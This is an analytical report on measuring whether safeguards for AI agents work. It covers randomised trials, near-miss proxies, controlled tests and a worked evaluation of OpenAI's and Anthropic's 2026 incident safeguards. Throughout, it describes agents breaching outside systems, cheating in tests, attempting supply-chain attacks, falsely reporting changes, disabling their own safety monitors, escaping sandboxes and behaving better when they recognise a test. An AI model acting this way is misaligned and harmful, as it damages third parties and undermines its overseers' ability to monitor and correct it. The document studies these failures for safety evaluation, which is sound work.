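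The main ethical objection to these experiments is that they leave some customers temporarily unprotected. The objection is weaker if the operator can't protect everyone immediately. If reviewers can take on only ten of forty customers in the first month, thirty must wait, and drawing lots is at least as fair as starting with those who complain most. If the operator can protect everyone at once, delaying protection for some is justified only if there is real doubt that the safeguard helps. The benefit of approval steps is uncertain because they slow work down and a reviewer with hundreds of requests may stop reading them. Operators should not randomise a clearly beneficial step, such as disconnecting a test machine that should never have had internet access. The operator can also block the most destructive actions in both groups and test the safeguard on milder ones, but it would then learn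 nothing about the worst cases.

Customers can consent to an experiment in their contracts, but a stranger whose website an agent damages has not consented to it. This is a good reason to limit experiments to actions that affect only consenting customers and that a backup can reverse.

A company's lawyers may object that the experiment creates written proof that the company left some customers unprotected. A short staggered introduction reduces this risk, since everyone soon gets the safeguard, but does not eliminate it. The groups can also influence each other. For example, reviewers who see an agent's mistakes at protected customers may write better instructions for all customers. Randomising whole customers instead of single tasks limits this influence but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

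### When near misses can stand in for harm

Most operators will never have enough incidents for these designs, so they may prefer to count near misses. Near misses are the dangerous events that end without harm, and they are related to incidents by

**incident rate = rate of dangerous events × share of them that end in harm**

Suppose the operator's agents attempt 300 unauthorised deletions in half a year and 2% succeed, which gives the 6 incidents. If better training halves the attempts to 150, the operator can easily detect the change. If 2% of attempts still succeed, incidents fall to 3. But if the training mainly removed clumsy attempts that other controls would have stopped anyway, the share that succeed could double to 4%, and there would still be 6 incidents.

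Near misses can replace incidents as the outcome measure only if the two have the same causes and the policy changes both by the same proportion. An approval step fails the second condition. It acts after the agent has proposed a deletion, so attempts would stay at 300 even if reviewers caught every one. Recorded near misses would rise, because each rejected deletion would now be logged. A better measure for this safeguard is the number of unauthorised changes that get past the reviewer, including small ones that are quickly reversed.

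A substitute outcome can mislead badly, as one drug trial showed. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, and doctors prescribed two drugs that suppressed them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, with 63 deaths among 755 patients against 26 among 743 on the placebo (Echt and colleagues, 1991).

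At BP's refinery in Texas City, the personal injury rate was a poor substitute measure of explosion risk because most injuries had different causes from explosions. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report (2007) found that the site's personal injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history. That rate mostly reflects events such as falls and cuts, and preventing falls does not stop a tower from overfilling. An independent panel chaired by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

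More relevant warnings came from the same vent system, which had eight serious releases between 1994 and 2004 by the Board's count. Six of them formed a flammable cloud near the ground. The releases had much the same causes as the explosion, and each was a good reason to replace the system. But the most informative near misses are often almost as rare as the harm, and eight events in a decade are hardly better for evaluating a policy than the operator's 6 in half a year.

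The belief that minor injuries predict disasters owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety managers drew these figures as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top by the same proportion.

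Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, disputed Heinrich's ratios of minor to severe injuries in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody can check the original ratios, because the records behind them are lost. Manuele also cited American workers' compensation claims from 1999 to 2003, when claims under $2,000 fell by 34% but claims over $50,000 fell by 7%. An evaluator who relied on small claims would have greatly overestimated progress on severe injuries.

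Other evidence supports a weaker version of the triangle. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on British railways. Only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency, though the samples may have been too small to detect differences in the other 18. These findings are compatible with Manuele's. A site with many minor accidents can be more dangerous than others even if a campaign against minor accidents would leave its worst hazards untouched. Heinrich's figures were for similar accidents, so a manager may learn something about the risk of forklift deaths from near misses with forklifts, but little about the risk of explosions.

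AI agents seem to need the same separation by type. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) reports tests of several models on simulated office work. Models that never failed on refunds or patient-record tickets often failed with confidential fields and planted documents, while Claude Opus 5.5 showed the opposite pattern. The most common failure was falsely claiming to have made a change, in 290 of the 918 runs with a violation. An operator could easily count such claims, but they may be unrelated to unauthorised deletions, just as falls are unrelated to explosions.

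### Making misbehaviour common enough to count

A controlled test puts agents in the same situation many times, and its designers can choose a situation where misbehaviour is common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

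In July 2026, UK AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. The tests weren't designed to measure misbehaviour, but the models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%). According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, these actions targeted real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

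Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Claude Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with Sol, and none of the remaining 44. If the runs were independent, the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol would have a p-value of about 0.03. They weren't, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. UK AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity, so the evidence that the two models differ is weaker than the p-value suggests. A randomised trial of a safeguard would have the same problem if agents in one group could leave messages for agents in the other.

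AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a difficult cybersecurity task, earlier attempts have failed and the internet appears to be available. Another AI model simulated everything outside the agent, so no action reached a real system. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted the runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved software project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

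Differences between rates this high require few runs. For two rates p and q with average m, the number needed on each side for 80% power at the 5% level is

**(1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² ÷ (p − q)²**

With p = 0.292 and q = 0.063, this gives 43. The table compares it with the rate in Anthropic's review, where 6 of 141,006 runs reached real systems.

| Starting rate | Cut to detect | Runs needed on each side |
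|---|---:|---:|
| 29.2% | 78% (to 6.3%) | 43 |
| 29.2% | 50% | 125 |
| 6 in 141,006 | 78% | 364,000 |
| 6 in 141,006 | 50% | 1.1 million |

For the same proportional cut, the test needs several thousand times fewer runs. The figure of 43 runs on each side is correct only if the runs are independent, but five runs of one scenario are likely to resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.5, each group of five carries as much information as 1.7 independent runs. The test then needs about 130 runs on each side, spread over 26 scenarios, which is still a small experiment.

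Part of the AISI study is very close to a policy evaluation. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early testing and added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Severe misbehaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The model, scenarios and grading were the same in both conditions, so few alternative explanations remain. Even if clustering cut the effective sample size to a third, the p-value would be about 0.01. Few real incident records could support such a clear conclusion about a single change in instructions.

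### What the tests give up

AISI switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks in both the July runs and the September simulation to see what the models themselves would do. The rates therefore don't describe the products customers use. The filters could even reverse the models' ranking. If they stopped 99% of Astra's severe attempts but only 90% of Sol's, Astra's rate would be 0.3% and Sol's 0.6%.

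The choice of tasks matters as much. OpenAI points out that in July nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and UK AISI acknowledges that errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. He is right that the 8.2% can't be used to predict what happens in ordinary use, but it can serve as a baseline for a second test under the same conditions with a new safeguard.

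Different tasks can also reverse a comparison between models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, cites another simulation, which had 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in that simulation, and Sol received 73. Astra's rate was therefore less than half of Sol's, but it was more than four times Sol's in AISI's scenarios. Both results can be correct because the simulations counted different behaviour. An operator choosing between the models would need to know which set of tasks is more like its own.

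Grading rules affect test results just as case definitions affect incident counts. In the tests of office work, new rulings on how to grade certain cases raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17% to 22% without any new runs.

A harder problem is that models may recognise a test and behave differently, which can bias a rate in either direction. A model that concludes that its environment is simulated may attack because it expects no real damage, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both when AISI ran the September scenarios on eight models. In its reasoning, Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for the others.

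The Claude models illustrate the opposite bias. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while three newer models did so in 1% or fewer. The newer models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised it in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the fall in malicious attempts came from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

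This effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If its successor is identical except that it recognises 90% of tests instead of 10%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 36% to 4%, even though behaviour outside the tests hasn't changed.

Agents' recorded reasoning helps interpret a low rate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of zero for the most severe step. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, whereas those of Opus 5.5 were mostly harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore do worse where the obstacles are smaller, although the researchers acknowledge that stated reasons may not be the real ones. Rates for the early steps were also a poor substitute for the rate of the last one, since all eight models frequently investigated an outside target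 and differed mainly in what they did next.

### Comparing test rates with deployment rates

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts behaviour in use is to publish a forecast and check it later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

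Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests, which is close to chance. The older tests use prompts that had caused trouble before, so they resemble the provocative scenarios that make misbehaviour easy to count.

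The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In simulation, the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 35.2 in real use. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the live product. Their method also did no better, on the overall measure they had chosen in advance, than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. An operator who wants to know whether a safeguard halved a rate can't rely on forecasts with errors this large. The ratio between two simulated rates could be more accurate, but only if both have similar errors.

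In the study, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour also varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this variation. In a before-and-after comparison, a policy that had no effect could therefore easily appear to have one.

Using real conversations largely solves the problem of models recognizing tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers gave the simulator the original code and records of past actions. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair then chose the simulated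 one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Companies can also turn real sessions into repeatable tests, as *TraceDance* (2026) does with 252,557 sessions from two agent systems. The situations are realistic, but a model's pass rate measures only its success on the selected cases. Estimating how often it fails in ordinary use would require knowing how often each situation arises.

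Even realistic simulations can miss very rare events. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. If all the failures occur in 1% of conversations, a million simulations of those would contain about 10 failures, and dividing their rate by 100 would give the rate for all conversations. But the developer has to know which 1% to sample, and a new ability or tool may create danger in other conversations.

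## A worked evaluation: the agent safeguards of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic face the operator's question on a larger scale. In July 2026, both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and they introduced safeguards over the following months. The public record can't settle whether those safeguards reduced the rate of agent incidents. The same list of incidents shows either a rise or a fall, depending on which dates an analyst uses.

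### When the safeguards began

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describe most of the measures. The table also includes later changes.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February to April | | Undoes three days of training after a model learns to cheat; freezes changes to training environments for about a month; starts a company-wide security effort |
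| July and early August | Pauses research runs that can execute code or reach the internet, then restores them case by case | Pauses cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models |
| 7 August | Extends monitoring to all use of its new model, Astra, with tools | |
| 18 August | Announces stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a two-week pause in some training | |
| 31 August | | Announces a monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time, stronger isolation and rules for outside testers |
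| September | Starts publishing incident reports sooner; pauses training of its most capable models | Adds pre-release tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents |
| 9 October | | Announces that it has switched off internet access in all internal testing |
| 29 October | Describes expanded monitoring of training, evaluations and internal coding agents | |

A before-and-after comparison needs a start date, and neither company's policy has an obvious one. OpenAI had restricted its riskiest research runs weeks before 18 August, and on that date many of the runs involving Astra were still waiting for the stricter controls. Anthropic's start date is harder to choose because the company gives part of the credit to its work in the spring. During the April freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of its training environments and repaired them before using them again. Nearly all of Anthropic's known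 incidents came after the policy began if it is dated from that freeze, but before it began if it is dated from 31 August.

The pauses also reduced exposure, so a quiet August could simply mean that fewer agents were running.

OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). If that is right, regression to the mean is less of a worry, because the company wasn't just responding to one bad month. But OpenAI also paused runs immediately after the breach. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, reads the response as partly a reaction to the breach and perhaps mainly to misaligned new models, citing Altman's remark to a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". If the new models were the main reason, incidents might have become more common without the safeguards, and even a flat rate would be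 a success.

### Claims about improvement

OpenAI's best evidence is a replay of the Hugging Face incident with the new monitoring in place. The system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents had left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). Under the August rules, staff who can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity, which would have stopped the agents about an hour after they escaped. The new system would therefore quite plausibly have prevented the breach. However, like the company's earlier replays, this one tests only a known failure.

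There was also a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection that fast could prevent a lot of damage, but the event still counts as an incident.

Anthropic's claims are more hedged. It suspects that its checks on training environments "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents", and that gaps in those checks may have contributed to the incidents that did occur. To test the idea, researchers trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

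That properly controlled comparison supports the claim that bad training environments can cause this kind of misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much the spring repairs achieved, because a model trained only on the worst environments has had much more exposure to flawed environments than one trained on a mixture in which perhaps a tenth are flawed.

The critics mostly focus on detection. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic has acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026)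 argued in December that AI companies had moved quickly to contain their agents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept pace.

These criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the safeguards failed. Casar's evidence of poor detection before August is also a reason to distrust any later rise in the count, because better detection alone can raise it.

### One list, two sets of dates

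Manifold's ledger covers agents of every kind, so a narrower list suits this question better. The list below contains 21 events in which agents running OpenAI's or Anthropic's models took unauthorised or deceptive actions. All first became public between July and October 2026. The list excludes incidents from system cards. It counts each event once if public accounts describe it separately, regardless of how many agents took part.

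- July (5 disclosures): the breach of Hugging Face, the OpenAI model that posted its results publicly against instructions, and Anthropic's first three incidents.
- August (1): the unauthorised actions during the UK AI Security Institute's tests.
- September (11): Anthropic's fourth incident; edits that OpenAI's agents made to a public wiki from 24 May to June, which SiliconANGLE covered; six reports that OpenAI published together, listed in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*; the leaked user images and the breach of an Australian government website, both reported by Free Press Journal; and the September training run.
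- October (4): a false tip that a Claude model sent to Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder; forms that another Claude model submitted to a government website, described by Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*; and two incidents from 3 and 6 October in which OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring, from The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

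The list is certainly incomplete, given the tally of over 80 cases in TechRadar.

| Month in 2026 | Events by date of disclosure | Events by date they began |
|---|---:|---:|
| January | 0 | 1 |
| April | 0 | 1 |
| May | 0 | 1 |
| July | 5 | 3 |
| August | 1 | 0 |
| September | 11 | 1 |
| October | 4 | 2 |
| Month not established | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 21 | 21 |

Six events were disclosed in the 48 days from 1 July to 17 August, and 15 in the 75 days from 18 August to 31 October. The daily rate of disclosure rose by 60%, which makes it look as if the safeguards made matters worse.

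Most of the later disclosures concern older events. The Claude model sent its false tip on 18 July, Anthropic found out on 28 September, and the public learned of it on 9 October, according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The incident falls after the August safeguards if counted by disclosure date, but it happened a month before OpenAI announced its measures and six weeks before Anthropic announced its own.

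The companies' rules for publishing incidents changed at almost the same time as their safeguards. OpenAI said that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in documents such as system cards. In September it committed to publishing incidents soon after observing them, even before fixing the behaviour, rather than holding them for a joint report. The 11 disclosures in September probably reflect this change more than the agents' behaviour that month.

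Event dates would solve the problem if they were complete, but the month is missing for 12 of the 21 events. Ten of the 12 can still be placed before the 18 August cut-off. Between May and 9 August, OpenAI discovered the behaviour described in its six joint reports, so all six events began before the cut-off. Three more had become public by the end of July. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, by TechRadar's count, which puts that event before 18 August too. That gives 16 events before the cut-off, 3 after it and 2 that could belong to either period, which makes the safeguards look very effective.

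However, the earlier period is much longer. The 75 days from 18 August to 31 October contain 3 to 5 of these events, and the 75 days before that contain 3 to 12, depending on the missing dates. The rate ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.25 (12 events, then 3) to 1.7 (3 events, then 5). Reporting delay makes even that range too favourable to the safeguards. At the median delay in Manifold's ledger, the later count as of 31 October would be less than half the earlier one even if the rate had not changed.

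The most recent part of Manifold's ledger has the same gap. Its 30 October edition listed no incidents from that month, although OpenAI had disclosed two on 20 October. Manifold may not have added them yet, or may not consider them harmful enough to include.

### Putting the uncertainties together

A better register would still leave a wide range of answers. Suppose that one existed and contained 20 incidents from the 90 days before the safeguards and 20 from the 90 days after. Every input in this calculation is an assumption. The true rate ratio follows from the recorded one:

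**true rate ratio = recorded ratio ÷ (change in exposure × change in detection × change in definition × delay factor)**

This example assumes that agents do twice as much work in the later period, that the companies detect between 1 and 3 times as large a share of incidents as before, and that a wider definition counts between 1 and 1.5 times as many events. The delay factor is 0.46, which is the value when an analyst counts on day 90 and the median delay is 70 days.

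If detection and the definition haven't changed, the true rate ratio is 1 ÷ (2 × 0.46), or 1.09. If detection has tripled and the definition has widened by half, it is 1 ÷ (2 × 3 × 1.5 × 0.46), or 0.24. The two counts of 20 are therefore consistent with anything from a slight increase in the rate to a fall of about three quarters.

Chance widens the range further. For two independent counts of 20, dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/20)), or about 1.86, gives an approximate 95% interval. Applying this to both ends of the range gives about 0.13 to 2.0, from a very large reduction to a doubling. These limits combine the most extreme inputs with extreme luck, so they are wider than an ordinary 95% interval. If incidents came in clusters, with an overdispersion factor of 3 as in Anthropic's July review, the range would be about 0.08 to 3.2.

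We can find out which input matters most by varying one at a time and holding the others in the middle of their ranges. With every input there, the true rate ratio is 0.51.

| What varies | Assumed range | True rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents detected | 1 to 3 times the old share | 0.89 to 0.30 |
| Breadth of the definition | 1 to 1.5 times the old one | 0.63 to 0.42 |
| Chance | 95% interval for 20 and 20 | 0.28 to 0.95 |

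The assumption about detection affects the result far more than the other assumption that varies. Detection could plausibly have tripled, because before the summer OpenAI didn't monitor all training and evaluation runs that used tools, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. If the companies could show that detection had exactly doubled, the full range would shrink from 0.13–2.0 to about 0.19–1.0, which would nearly rule out an increase.

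The calculation uses a single value for exposure, which makes it look more certain than it should. Customers probably gave agents more work over these months, but many of the known incidents happened in research and testing, where both companies had paused runs. If exposure there halved instead of doubling, the middle estimate would rise from 0.51 to 2.05, and the safeguards would appear to have doubled the incident rate. No assumption about detection in the table changes the estimate as much. An analyst would learn more from finding out, even roughly, whether exposure rose or fell than from spending the same effort refining the case definition.

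Even the true rate ratio isn't the effect of the safeguards, since OpenAI also brought a new flagship model into use in September.

### Whether to keep them

The companies have to decide without knowing the effect. A simple rule is to keep a safeguard if

**expected incidents without it × expected proportional cut × cost per incident > cost of the safeguard**

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the runs it monitors. If those runs cost $50 million in half a year (an invented figure), monitoring would cost $10 million. Suppose there is a 50% chance of another breach like the one at Hugging Face in that time, and monitoring halves it to 25%. Monitoring then pays for itself if a breach costs more than $40 million. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A total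 of $40 million seems plausible once staff time, the two-week training pause, delayed research and harm to outsiders are included.

If monitoring had only an even chance of working at all, the threshold would be $80 million. A company that fears an incident much worse than July's would still keep the monitoring, while an operator that mostly worries about small, reversible deletions might not. The decision depends at least as much on the severity of the worst possible incidents as on the rate ratio, and incident counts provide almost no information about that severity.

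Evidence on how a safeguard works can also justify keeping it. An agent without a network connection can't reach a stranger's website, provided the isolation holds, and knowing this doesn't require years of incident records. Some measures also take almost no effort. For example, Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in every prompt what the agent may and may not touch, and to phrase limits as instructions instead of as facts about the environment. The UK AI Security Institute's experiment with one added sentence about scope supports this rule better than any count of real incidents could.

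The first argument against keeping an unproven safeguard is its cost. OpenAI said the security work as a whole involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring adds overhead to every run, so a company under commercial pressure will eventually ask whether it is worth the money.

A more serious objection is that safeguards can give false assurance. Anthropic admits that its evaluations had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as their one layer of defence, and the incidents showed that this was not enough. Automated checks on its training environments had raised valid warnings, but human reviewers dismissed them as false alarms. Both safeguards gave the company some reason to feel protected, and turning off internet access could do the same. It will almost eliminate incidents on outside websites during internal tests, but customers' agents still use the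 internet, and a clean test record wouldn't show that the models had become any safer there.

A safeguard can also displace a better one. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers into the same kind of work. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to its new secure environments, which suggests that the pause had delayed some of that research too. Human attention may be the scarcest resource. By spring, training environments were being flagged faster than Anthropic's staff could fix or remove them. Another monitor that sends alerts to the same people might make their decisions worse.

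On balance, both companies should keep the isolation and the instructions about scope, because these add little burden relative to the possible harm and there is good evidence for how they work. They should also keep the monitoring for their most capable models. For lower-risk work, the 20% overhead is large enough to justify a randomised test, for example of checks at different intervals, with a date set in advance for deciding whether to continue. If a company can't show that a safeguard against severe harm works, it shouldn't cite the safeguard as proof that the problem is solved, but the lack of evidence is a weak reason to remove it.

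### What the companies would have to publish

Outsiders currently get very little to work with. In Manifold's review of disclosures, companies had not fully revealed 92% of the core details about how an agent was set up, such as its model version and instructions (IT Brew). Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators of agent incidents should have activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools involved. That would help to explain individual incidents. An evaluation of the safeguards also needs data on all the runs in which nothing went wrong:

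- For each safeguard, the date it started on each type of work, and the dates of every pause and later adjustment.
- The number of runs and tool calls per week, separated by model version, type of task and level of internet access, for at least six months on either side.
- One written case definition, with every event near the change coded under both the old and the new version.
- For each event, the dates on which it began, staff found it and the company disclosed it, and a permanent identifier such as the ones Enkrypt AI assigns, so that registers don't count it twice.
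- Attempts, blocked attempts and completed actions as separate totals, with real harm kept apart from demonstrations.
- An estimate of how many incidents the monitors miss.

OpenAI already has part of the last item. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes a first screen for signs of trouble, followed by closer review of a random 5% of the activity that passes it. If reviewers found 3 incidents in such a sample, an estimated 60 or so would have passed the screen, with a 95% interval from roughly 12 to 175. The most advanced training runs and internal coding agents skip this screen and go straight to a second layer, so they would need their own random sample. The estimate would also miss incidents that the closer review fails to recognise.

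AI companies can't be the only source of incident records. A TechRadar article, written by someone who sells security products, recommends that organisations affected by agents store their own logs where the agents can't reach them and publish near misses. These records would help check what AI companies report. But organisations often delete logs after 90 days, according to the article, and OpenAI notified Australia after 84. An organisation that learns of an incident that late has about a week to save the evidence.

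The most useful step would be to run the new monitors over the old logs. OpenAI has done this for the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has searched hundreds of millions of past transcripts, so both could probably do it for a random sample of runs from the months before the safeguards. Applying the same monitor and definition to runs from before and after the safeguards would remove two of the calculation's assumptions, and reporting delay would hardly matter. There might also be enough events to detect a halving of the rate. The public list has only 21, but Mills reported tens of thousands of cases, which could be enough even if clustering reduced them to a few hundred independent events.
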